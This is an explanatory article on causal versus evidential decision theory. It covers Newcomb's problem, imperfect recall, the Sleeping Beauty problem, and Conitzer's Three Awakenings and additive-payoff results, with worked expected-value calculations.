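# Failures of causal decision theory when agents cannot coordinate across decisions

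## Causal decision theory and the problem of coordinating with oneself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value given that the act is performed, counting what the act is evidence for. CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

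CDT evaluates one choice at a time. This causes no problem when choices are independent or when a single agent can coordinate them. It becomes a problem when the payoff depends on several choices jointly and the choosers cannot coordinate. The choosers may be different people, copies of one agent, or one person on successive days. Each choice can then be the best by causal standards, even though a different combination of choices would have produced a better result.

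Most philosophers came to this problem through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor, while game theorists came to it by studying players who forget. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists largely left out players with imperfect recall until Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) argued, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, that such players raise questions that don't arise for players with perfect recall.

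### Two formulas for expected value

A student might reason that she should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. This ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. An expected value therefore has to use the probability of each state of the world *if* the agent performs the act, and CDT and EDT disagree about what this "if" means.

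For EDT it means ordinary conditional probability. Take an act A, possible states S₁, S₂ and so on, and let U stand for the value of an outcome. Then the evidential expected value is

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). It measures how likely the state is, given the news that the agent does A.

News and influence can come apart. If a coin has an unknown bias, heads on the first toss is evidence for heads on the second, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, therefore started from a different question: for each act, what would happen if one performed it? Write A > S for "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". The causal expected value is

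EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Robert Stalnaker had proposed this in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. When the act A has no influence on the state Sᵢ, P(A > Sᵢ) equals P(Sᵢ), however strongly A and Sᵢ are correlated.

Lewis later gave a version without conditionals:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act. The versions of causal decision theory agree in the standard cases, and Lewis's makes it easiest to see why coordination is hard. Each Kᵢ includes the acts of other choosers, as well as any of the agent's own acts at other times that the present act does not influence. The present choice cannot change the probabilities of these acts.

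### Newcomb's problem

The two formulas give different results in a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) presented to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The prediction has already been made, and the agent knows all of this.

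| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and count value in dollars. The evidential formula gives

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

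so EDT favours one box by a wide margin. The predictor need not be anything like this good. With these sums of money, one box comes out ahead at any reliability above 50.05 per cent.

For the causal formula, let q be the agent's probability that the predictor expected one box. Nothing the agent does now can change the prediction, so the same q goes into both lines:

- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

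Taking both is better by exactly $1,000 whatever q is. This is the dominance argument in algebraic form, since the lower entry in each column of the table is $1,000 more than the upper one, and the agent's choice does not affect which column applies.

People who take one box mostly leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality. They say that, given what was already in the boxes, each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Howard Sobel argues that this reply holds even if the predictor is perfect. A causal decision theorist can also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

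### Judging a choice and judging a policy

This concession relies on a distinction between an act and a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an act, or a probability for each act, for every situation the agent may face. Its ex ante expected payoff is its expected total payoff, judged before the first choice. If the predictor works by examining the agent, then before the examination a policy of taking one box is worth $900,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $101,000. CDT assigns these values because the policy can still influence the prediction at that stage. Once the agent is in front of the boxes, the choice can no longer influence the prediction, so CDT values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

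An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when choosing, and a policy must treat all of them alike. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, an agent cannot plan to go left at one point and right at another in the same set, and at most it can plan to toss a coin at each.

A common objection to having decision theory evaluate policies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives on the causal side, is that the principle of maximising expected value applies to things under an agent's direct control, meaning things the agent can adopt at will and at once. Nobody can make next week's choice today. On this view, a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, and a poor total does not by itself show that any of them was irrational. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has raised objections to CDT that assume a rival principle for sequences.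 One side can therefore see the same lost money as a refutation of CDT while the other sees it as bad luck in the agent's circumstances, and further calculation will not settle the disagreement.

The issue rarely arises for agents with perfect recall, which always remember which information sets they have passed through and what they did at each. In ordinary decision problems, with stable preferences and no predictor reading the agent's policy, such an agent has what Piccione and Rubinstein call the "no single improvement" property, which means that if it cannot gain at any information set by changing only the act prescribed there, its policy is already optimal. It can work out its choices one at a time, from last to first, without losing anything.

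Imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it once knew or did, breaks this equivalence. In the extreme form, absentmindedness, the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced its current choice. An absentminded agent also needs a belief about where it is in time, which other agents can usually do without.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about when or where one is, or which copy one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The standard puzzle about them is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening they put her back to sleep and erase her memory of it, so she can't tell the awakenings apart. She knows the procedure. The puzzle is how confident she should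 be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

Halfers answer 1/2. She gave heads a probability of 1/2 before the experiment, and she learns nothing new when she wakes, since she already knew that she would wake at least once.

Thirders answer 1/3. If the experimenters ran the procedure 1,000 times, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so one awakening in three follows heads. Another argument for 1/3 doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday should be equally likely, since Beauty cannot tell them apart. Given that it is Monday, heads and tails should be equally likely, since the coin is fair. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them follows heads. A halfer has to reject one of these premises. Lewis, a halfer, rejected the second. He held that Beauty should raise her credence in heads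 to 2/3 if someone tells her that it is Monday.

"Thirding" and "halfing" name methods, not the fractions 1/3 and 1/2, as Conitzer (2015) points out in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Thirding weights each possible history by the number of indistinguishable awakenings it contains, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Here this gives (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. If tails meant four awakenings instead of two, a thirder would give heads 1/5. A halfer does not count awakenings and would stay at 1/2.

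The dispute is still open, and it matters to CDT because these beliefs enter the causal formula as probabilities. An act that is rewarded only if the coin landed heads looks better to a halfer than to a thirder. A poor result in such a case may therefore come from CDT, from the rule for self-locating belief, or from their combination. Conitzer separates these possible sources using additive payoffs, in which each choice adds a fixed amount to a shared total regardless of the other choices.

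### What keeps choosers from coordinating

Agents may be unable to coordinate across decisions for several reasons. One is lack of memory. For example, a patient who should take one tablet a day may visit the medicine cabinet twice, keep no notes, and not know on either visit whether there has been or will be another. An agent can also be in this position without amnesia. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that a driver may remember every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that the current one is the seventeenth.

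Lack of communication has a similar effect. Two colleagues lose each other in a foreign city with dead phones, and each must decide whether to wait at the station or at the hotel. They want the same thing and could easily agree on a place if they could talk. In 1957 the game theorist John Isbell suggested that imperfect recall can describe an organisation whose members share the same interests but act at different times and places and cannot keep each other informed. The forgetful individual and the scattered team then have the same decision tree. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that notions of equilibrium, which normally belong to games between several players, also appear in these single-player games because a forgetful agent has more trouble coordinating its actions with those it takes at other times.

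The remaining handicap is the inability to bind a later choice, which can affect even an agent who remembers everything. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Sunday that the predictor will examine her that evening and that she will face Newcomb's boxes on Monday. If she cares only about expected dollars, she would pay up to $799,000 on Sunday for a device that forces her to take one box. If no such device is for sale, she will take both boxes on Monday, even though she remembers her plan to take one.

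### Unstable combinations and unselected ones

One way to see how a good combination of choices gets lost is to ask whether the choosers would keep it if they already had it. A policy is a CDT equilibrium if the agent cannot expect to gain by changing a single choice while all other choices stay fixed. The definition in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) has the agent consider departing from the policy "just this one time" while following it at every other decision point. In the 2023 paper on single-player games, those other points explicitly include the ones that look identical to the present one. Here, a combination is stable if it passes this test.

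In some cases the good combination is not stable. A familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, two isolated people who think alike and know it. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each twin then gains 1 by defecting, whether the other cooperates or defects. Under CDT, each should therefore defect whatever she believes about the other, and both end up with 1.

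With a single forgetful agent this should look odd at first. All the selves share one payoff, so how could any of them gain by leaving the best combination? None could, if every combination were open to them. But selves in the same information set have to follow the same rule, and the best combination may require them to act differently. Give the patient 10 for one tablet, −20 for two and 0 for none. One tablet is out of reach as a fixed plan, since he cannot tell his visits apart. The best he can plan without randomising is to take none. Yet at the cabinet, holding fixed that he abstains on the other visit, he gains 10 by taking a tablet now. If he reasons that way on both visits he gets −20. (Randomising would help him, and it changes the analysis of stability too.)

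In the other kind of failure, the best combination of choices is stable, but so is a worse one. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent first chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The best policy is R followed by r, but L followed by l is also stable. Suppose, for illustration, that R and r together yield 2, L and l together yield 1, and any mismatch yields 0. An agent who is sure that she will later play l does best to choose L now, and an agent who is sure that she earlier played L does best to choose l. If she gives probability p to playing r later, R is worth 2p and L is worth 1 − p, so she should choose R only if p is above 1/3. CDT takes p as an input and does not require it to be high, even though both selves want the same outcome and can see what it is. Several options may each look best on the supposition that one takes them. According to the Stanford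 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how to choose among them is an open problem for CDT, though Paul Weirich has proposed a method.

The two failures call for different repairs. Talking would not help the twins, because each would still do better by breaking any agreement they made, so they need something that binds them. The agent with L and R needs only to remember a plan. If she settles on R and r at the start and later remembers the plan, though not what she actually did, she has no reason to depart from it.

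## Three Awakenings, a game that causal reasoning loses

One of the simplest cases of a forgetful agent who cannot keep to her best plan came out of the dispute between halfers and thirders about belief. Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, asked how self-locating (*de se*) beliefs should enter into theories of rational choice, and devised a game in which a thirder seems to choose badly.

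### Shaw's Waking Game

Experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, she knows the rules but cannot tell the awakenings apart. Every time she wakes, she presses one of two buttons, Left or Right. After the experiment, they pay her as follows.

| Coin | What Beauty pressed | Payment |
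|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | $400 |
| Heads | Right | $200 |
| Tails | Left on all four days | $100 |
| Tails | Right on all four days | $200 |
| Tails | Left on Monday, Right at least once later | $200 |
| Tails | Right on Monday, Left at least once later | $100 |

Always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 1/2 × $400 + 1/2 × $100 = $250. Always pressing Right pays $200 however the coin lands. If Beauty could decide on Sunday what she will press, and cared only about expected dollars, she would choose Left.

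Suppose she is a thirder and a causal decision theorist, and she has just woken up. She gives 1/5 to heads (in which case it is Monday), 1/5 to tails and Monday, and 3/5 to tails and a later day. Shaw stipulates that she may not randomise, and that she has watched many earlier runs of the experiment and become convinced that a subject presses the same button at every awakening. So she thinks her other presses, if any, are all Left or all Right. Conitzer sets out the calculation.

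If her other presses are Left:

- Left now: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 100 = $160
- Right now: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 200 = $180

If her other presses are Right:

- Left now: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 200 + 3/5 × 100 = $180
- Right now: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 200 + 3/5 × 200 = $200

Pressing Right is worth $20 more either way, so she presses Right. She does the same at every awakening and leaves with $200, $50 less than always pressing Left is worth.

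Pressing Right instead of Left costs Beauty $200 if the coin landed heads, makes no difference on Monday after tails, and gains her $100 on any later day after tails. With her credences, the expected gain from pressing Right is 3/5 × $100 − 1/5 × $200 = $20. But the $100 is the same $100 on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Changing all four tails presses from Left to Right raises the payment from $100 to $200 only once. On each of the later days Beauty correctly thinks that her present press, taken alone, would make a difference of $100, and calculating the expected gain with the thirder's credences adds these differences up.

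A halfer who splits her credence in tails evenly over the four days has credences of 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8 instead of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Pressing Right changes her expected payment by 3/8 × 100 − 1/2 × 200 = −$62.50, so she presses Left and gets the $250.

This looks like it supports halfing, and Conitzer reports that Shaw argued that the halfer chooses correctly and the thirder wrongly, whether they follow CDT or EDT. But Shaw concludes more broadly that standard decision theories fail in special cases of self-locating uncertainty, and that the rational choice sometimes doesn't depend on one's credences about things like which day it is. If so, a large class of strategies for working out how to update these credences is in doubt. Shaw also questions how much it matters to work this out.

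### The same loss without a coin

Conitzer responded by removing the coin toss. In his game, Three Awakenings, the experimenters wake Beauty three times, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and she again has no memory of earlier awakenings. The payment depends only on how many times she presses Right.

| Presses of Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about this game. On waking, Beauty should give each day a probability of 1/3, though this hardly matters because the game treats all three days alike. Her decision depends on what she presses at the other two awakenings, which she doesn't know.

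Pressing Right exactly once pays the most, $300, but she can't do this with a fixed plan, which has her press the same button each time. Her only fixed plans are always Left, which pays $200, and always Right, which pays $100.

Suppose she believes, as in Shaw's game, that her other two presses match each other. She can then reason as follows.

| Her other two presses | Left now | Right now | Gain from Right |
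|---|---|---|---|
| Both Left | no Rights, $200 | one Right, $300 | $100 |
| Both Right | two Rights, $0 | three Rights, $100 | $100 |

She doesn't know which row she is in, but Right is $100 better in both, so she presses Right. At the other awakenings she has the same information and reasons the same way. She presses Right all three times and ends up with $100, when never pressing it would have given her $200.

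A gain of $100 at every awakening can add up to a loss of $100 because the effect of pressing Right depends on how many of the other presses are also Right. Going from no presses of Right to one adds $100, going from one to two loses $300, and going from two to three adds $100, for a total of −$100. When the other two presses match, the present press can only take the count from zero to one or from two to three, so Beauty never weighs the step from one to two, where the loss occurs.

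This is also why the game needs three awakenings. Conitzer remarks that Robert Stalnaker's older example, in which a man called O'Leary wakes twice in his trunk, has only two. With two awakenings and a payment that depends only on the number of Rights, there is no middle step to miss. If pressing Right pays more whether the other press is Left or Right, then two Rights must pay more than none, and the reasoning leads to the better plan.

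Beauty's position is also not quite the same as that of the forgetful patient at the medicine cabinet. Neither of his fixed plans is stable, because he does best to do the opposite of what he does on the other visit. Beauty does have a stable plan, but it is the bad one, always Right. If she is sure that she presses Right on the other days, pressing Left once would reduce her payment from $100 to nothing. In the terms of *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, always Right is a CDT equilibrium and always Left, the better plan, is not. The paper's formal definition adds up the gain from a single departure over every decision point in the information set, weighted by the chance of reaching it. In Three Awakenings this triples the $100 but doesn't change which plan is an equilibrium. The analysis changes if Beauty can randomise, because she then has more plans to choose from.

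### Consistency in Other Rounds

Beauty's argument relies on her belief that her other two presses match. Conitzer calls this assumption *Consistency in Other Rounds*. Beauty accepts it if, on waking, she gives zero credence to having several other awakenings with the same information and acting differently in some of them than in others. She can accept it without believing that her present press matches the other two.

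Without some such belief the argument fails. If one of the other presses is Left and the other is Right, then pressing Right now takes the count from one to two, and the payment falls from $300 to $0. Let m be Beauty's probability that her other two presses differ. Pressing Right is then worth

100 × (1 − m) − 300 × m = 100 − 400m

dollars more than pressing Left, which is positive only if m is below 1/4. So she doesn't have to be certain that the other presses match, but she does have to be fairly confident.

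It is odd to hold this belief while treating the present press as free to go either way. Beauty's evidence is that subjects press the same button at *every* awakening, including the present one. If she takes the evidence at face value, she can be sure that she will leave with either $200 or $100. Yet she compares $300 with $200, and $100 with $0, even though she is certain not to receive $300 or $0.

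Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, thinks CDT goes wrong by letting the values of "epistemically impossible outcomes", which the agent's own knowledge rules out, influence her decision. He bases this diagnosis on a different kind of case, a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. But the diagnosis fits Three Awakenings well, since $300 and $0 are epistemically impossible outcomes.

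A causal decision theorist can reply that the causal formula uses what *would* happen if Beauty pressed Right, which can differ from what she expects to be true given that she does press Right. A 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out the reasoning for a Beauty who may accept or reject a bet each time she wakes, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose that pressing Left is the rational choice, and that Beauty is rational and knows it. Then she can be sure that she presses Left on the other two days. If she pressed Right today, her presses on the other days would not change, because nothing she does today affects them, and she would get $300 instead of $200. So Left is not the rational choice by the causal standard, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that Right is the rational choice. Then she presses Right on the other days, and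 pressing Left today would give her $0 instead of $100, so this supposition leads to no contradiction.

Causal decision theorists interpret the question "what would happen if I pressed Right?" in a non-backtracking sense. They hold fixed everything the act would not cause, and do not reason backwards to what must have been different for the act to occur. This rules out arguing that if Beauty pressed Right today, she would have to be the kind of person who presses Right, and so would have pressed it yesterday too.

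So a causal decision theorist can consistently accept Consistency in Other Rounds and still treat her present press as free to differ from the others. She reasons in much the same way in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where nobody who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 but the dominance argument still uses that payoff. Anyone who accepts that argument has no obvious reason to reject Beauty's.

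It is also doubtful that literal impossibility causes the trouble. Suppose Beauty's finger has an independent 1 per cent chance of slipping on each press. Payments of $300 and $0 are then unlikely but possible. If she intends the same button on both of the other days, the chance that those two presses differ is about 2 per cent, and pressing Right today still gains her about $92. CDT makes the same recommendation and leads to much the same loss. A better criticism is therefore that CDT gives too much weight to outcomes that are improbable given the act, which is the old complaint about Newcomb's problem.

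Beauty's reasoning doesn't depend on a mistake about what will happen, either. Once she follows it through, she expects to press Right every day and leave with $100. She still prefers Right, because her alternative today is $0. The blog post defends the losing bettor on these grounds, arguing that if she could ensure that she bets on neither day, she should, but she can only control what she does now.

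One reader of the post objected that Beauty, unlike a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cares what the other chooser wins, since the other chooser is herself. This is true but doesn't help her, because every figure she compares in Three Awakenings is already the total for all three days.

More worryingly, the payments in Three Awakenings aren't rigged against causal decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, they can complain that the predictor left their box empty. In Three Awakenings, everyone plays under the same rules, and those who press Left do better. The post considers this objection to causal decision theory for a two-player version of its bet, and replies that causal decision theorists do worse there only because they play alongside other causal decision theorists. If one of them played alongside an evidential decision theorist, she would come out ahead. That seems a fair answer when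 the players are different people, but it is less satisfying for Beauty, because her fellow players are herself at other awakenings.

### Wrong beliefs that earn more

Conitzer uses a variation on the game to show how this bears on the dispute about belief. The experiment now starts with the toss of a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. After heads, Beauty plays Three Awakenings as before. After tails, she also wakes three times, but she gets $100 for each press of Left and nothing for pressing Right. She doesn't learn how the coin landed until the game is over.

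Since she wakes three times in either case, halfers and thirders agree that on waking she should be 99 per cent confident of heads. Assuming Consistency in Other Rounds, pressing Right gains $100 after heads and loses $100 after tails, so its expected gain is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = $98

and she presses Right. Judged before the coin toss, a policy of always pressing Right is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = $99.

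Now suppose that Beauty has the probabilities reversed and is 99 per cent confident of *tails*. She calculates that pressing Right has an expected gain of 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 100 = −$98, so she presses Left. The coin still lands heads 99 per cent of the time, so always pressing Left has an expected payment of 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201, more than double what she would expect to receive without the mistake.

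The exact size of the error doesn't matter. She presses Left and earns the $201 if her credence in heads is below 1/2, and presses Right and earns $99 if it is above 1/2. The correct credence is well above 1/2, so she earns $99 with that credence or any close to it.

People sometimes profit from false beliefs. Conitzer mentions someone who bets on red once at roulette, thinking it comes up two-thirds of the time, and wins. Nobody would take that one lucky spin as evidence that the belief was true. Beauty's inverted belief, however, gives her the higher *ex ante* expected payoff, calculated with the true probabilities, and she would keep earning more with it if the experimenters ran the game a thousand times. Earning more over many repetitions would normally seem a very reasonable test of whether her credences are correct, but here it favours credences that are plainly wrong.

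Payoffs can show which beliefs are correct only if agents with correct beliefs do at least as well as agents with incorrect ones. The coin-toss version shows that a causal decision theorist cannot assume this in general.

Three Awakenings undercuts the use of Shaw's game against thirding. The thirder loses $50 in Shaw's game, but Three Awakenings produces the same kind of loss with credences that nobody disputes, and halfers lose too. A small change to Shaw's payments also reverses the result. Suppose that Left after heads pays $290 instead of $400. Always pressing Left is then worth $195, so always pressing Right, at $200, is better. The thirder still presses Right, because she calculates a gain of 3/5 × 100 − 1/5 × 90 = $42. The halfer calculates that Right changes the expected payment by 3/8 × 100 − 1/2 × 90 = −$7.50, so she presses Left and does worse. It would be strange if the correct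 answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depended on the size of this payment.

The same credence can also lead to different payoffs under different decision theories. Conitzer, in *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, describes a bet that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. At each awakening in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty experiment, Beauty may accept a bet that pays her 11 if the coin landed heads and costs her 10 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers only the bet in front of her, values it at 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 = 0.5, and accepts. After tails she accepts twice, so her policy is worth 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 20 = −4.5. A halfer who follows EDT treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts on the other day too, so she values accepting at −4.5 and declines. Both halfers give heads a probability of 1/2, so even if the bet shows that something is wrong with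 the first one, it doesn't show that the fault is in her credence.

Conitzer acknowledges that one could take Three Awakenings as a refutation of CDT. He says that a reader can avoid some of his conclusions by dismissing CDT, and that persuading someone to do so might be a more significant effect of his examples than the one he intended. He also grants that the game may help evidential decision theorists, who would press Left, argue for their view. But he is "not willing to go that far." He concludes instead that, because CDT is so prominent, philosophers should be cautious about using the results of choices to decide which credences are correct.

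He leaves open that payoffs can sometimes tell us something about beliefs. He attributes the failure in Three Awakenings to the way the effect of each press depends on the other presses, which Beauty can neither remember nor control. This reason for distrusting the payoffs would not apply to a game without that dependence.

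## Additive payoffs: when separate choices need no coordination

Conitzer calls games without this dependence additive. He proves that in every additive game a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest *ex ante* expected payoff available, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not.

### The two conditions

Let r be the result of the coin toss. One toss at the start can supply all the chance that a game needs, because the experimenters can keep parts of the result hidden for as long as they like. A game is additive if it meets two conditions for every r:

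- Beauty's choices do not affect her other awakenings. They change neither how many there are nor what she knows in them.
- Her choices affect the payoff independently. Switching one choice changes the total by the same amount, whatever she chooses at the other awakenings.

The second condition amounts to a formula. If Beauty wakes n times and chooses a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

payoff = c(r) + π₁(a₁) + π₂(a₂) + … + πₙ(aₙ)

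where c(r) is a constant that she cannot influence and each π term depends on r and on one choice only. To get the formula from the condition, start with a default sequence, such as Left every time, and let c(r) be what it pays. Then replace the default choices with the actual ones, one at a time. Each replacement adds some amount to the payoff, and by the second condition this amount is the same whichever replacements came before it.

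Three Awakenings meets the first condition, since Beauty wakes three times and knows the same things each time, whatever she presses. It fails the second condition because the first press of Right adds $100 but the next subtracts $300. Payments of $200, $300, $400 and $500 would satisfy it, because each press of Right would then add $100.

The payoffs in Shaw's Waking Game are not additive either. Suppose the coin lands tails and Beauty presses Left on Monday. Pressing Right on Tuesday gains her $100 if she presses Left on the two remaining days, but nothing if she presses Right on either of them, because a single Right after Monday is enough to secure the $200. The thirder's loss in this game is therefore not a counterexample to Conitzer's result.

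### Why the causal thirder gets the most

It helps to have an example in view. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, as in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, and chooses Left or Right each time. At a heads awakening, Left adds 3 to her total and Right adds nothing. At each tails awakening, Right adds 2 and Left adds nothing. Judged on Sunday, the two fixed plans are worth

- always Left: 1/2 × 3 = 3/2
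- always Right: 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2

A thirder who wakes gives each of the three possible awakenings a credence of 1/3. By her lights the present choice is worth

- Left: 1/3 × 3 = 1
- Right: 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3

so she chooses Right, which is also the better plan. Her two figures differ from the Sunday ones, but each is exactly two-thirds of the Sunday figure for the same button, so they come in the same order. The proof shows that something like this happens in every additive game.

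Let v stand for a possible awakening, r(v) for the coin result that leads to it, and π_v(a) for what the act a adds to the payoff there. A policy prescribes one act, a_I, for each information set I. Leaving out the constants c(r), the *ex ante* expected payoff of the policy is the sum, over all possible awakenings, of P(r(v)) times what the prescribed act adds at v. Conitzer sorts the terms of this sum by information set:

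Σ_I [ Σ_{v in I} P(r(v)) × π_v(a_I) ]

The only act in the bracket for a given I is a_I, so the best policy maximizes each bracket separately. This step requires additivity, which Three Awakenings lacks because what a press on Monday adds depends on what Beauty presses on the other days.

Now suppose that Beauty wakes in I. Let n(I, r) be the number of times that she wakes in I if the coin result is r. As a thirder, her credence in being at a particular awakening v in I is

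P(v | I) = P(r(v)) / N_I, where N_I = Σᵣ P(r) × n(I, r)

N_I is the expected number of awakenings in I. In the example it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2.

As a causal decision theorist, she picks the act a with the highest value of Σ_{v in I} P(v | I) × π_v(a). Her other choices add to the total as well, but they add the same amount whichever act she picks now, so she can ignore them. She has no need of Consistency in Other Rounds or any other belief about what she does at other awakenings. Inserting the thirder's credence gives

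(1 / N_I) × Σ_{v in I} P(r(v)) × π_v(a)

The sum is the bracket from the *ex ante* calculation, except for the division by N_I. Her act does not affect N_I, because the first condition prevents her choices from creating or cancelling awakenings. The act that looks best to her on waking therefore makes the bracket largest. Since this holds in every information set, her separate choices together form the best policy.

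Randomising wouldn't get Beauty any more, since a random choice contributes an average of what the acts contribute. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains that, in general, absentmindedness brings higher powers of the choice probabilities into the payoff formula, which can make a random choice better than any fixed one. With additive payoffs, the higher powers cancel. If Beauty wakes twice, earns 1 for each Right and presses Right with probability p each time, her expected payoff is 2p² + 2p(1 − p), which equals 2p.

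### How the causal halfer loses

In the same example, a halfer assigns probability 1/2 each to heads and tails on waking. She values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she chooses Left every time. This policy earns her 3/2 on average, when she could have averaged 2.

The halfer counts the payment of 2 for Right only once, although an agent whose policy is to press Right receives it twice after tails. The thirder also counts only the payment for her present choice, but her higher credence in tails makes up for this. It doesn't matter how the halfer splits her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday, because the payments are the same on both days.

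Whether the halfer's method does harm depends on the size of the prizes. Suppose a heads awakening pays h for Left and each tails awakening pays t for Right. Always choosing Left is the better plan only when h is more than 2t, but the halfer chooses Left whenever h is more than t, so she chooses wrongly when h is between t and 2t. If tails led to ten awakenings, she would choose wrongly whenever h was between t and 10t.

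Halfers disagree about how to extend their view beyond the original problem, and Beauty can lose money by following one popular extension even when the number of awakenings is always the same. Under this extension, the Halfer Rule, she discards the possible worlds that her evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, regardless of how many awakenings they contain. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, tested the rule with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday. The experimenters show her how the first coin landed on Monday and how the second landed on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, she can exclude only the world where both coins landed tails. The Halfer Rule then gives each of the other three worlds a probability of 1/3, and the coins match in only one of them, so her probability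 that they match is 1/3. Seeing tails also leads her to 1/3. On Sunday she rightly thought the chance of a match was 1/2, as a thirder does throughout, and she knew that she would move to 1/3 whatever she saw.

For example, suppose that at each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins $4 if the coins differ and loses $5 if they match. This is an additive game. A causal decision theorist who uses the Halfer Rule values the bet at 2/3 × $4 − 1/3 × $5 = $1, so she takes it both times, and her total expected loss is $1.

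A halfer can avoid this by treating her present awakening as a random draw from those that actually occur, which brings her back to 1/2. But if Beauty sleeps through any day whose coin landed tails, as in Conitzer's next variant, the random-draw method also gives 1/3. Her belief on seeing heads therefore depends on whether the experimenters would have woken her to see tails. She still takes the same bet at each awakening, and doing so now costs her 50 cents on average.

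### Dutch books

The causal halfer's losses so far are losses on average. A Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, would be more embarrassing. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, constructed one against halfers by adding a Sunday bet to the kind of awakening bet that a causal halfer wrongly accepts. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, restates it with a small margin in Beauty's favour on each bet. If the margin is $1, the bets look like this:

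| Coin | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each awakening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11, once | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9, twice | −$2 |

On Sunday, both halfers and thirders give heads a probability of 1/2, so they value the first bet at $1.50. When she wakes, a causal halfer values the second bet at 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 9 = $1. She accepts it every time she wakes and loses $2 in total however the coin lands. A thirder values the second bet at 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 9, or about −$2.33, and declines it.

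Hitchcock designed the bets to be fair. His bookie goes to sleep when Beauty does and wakes on the same schedule with the same amnesia, so he never knows more than she does and has to offer the second bet at every awakening.

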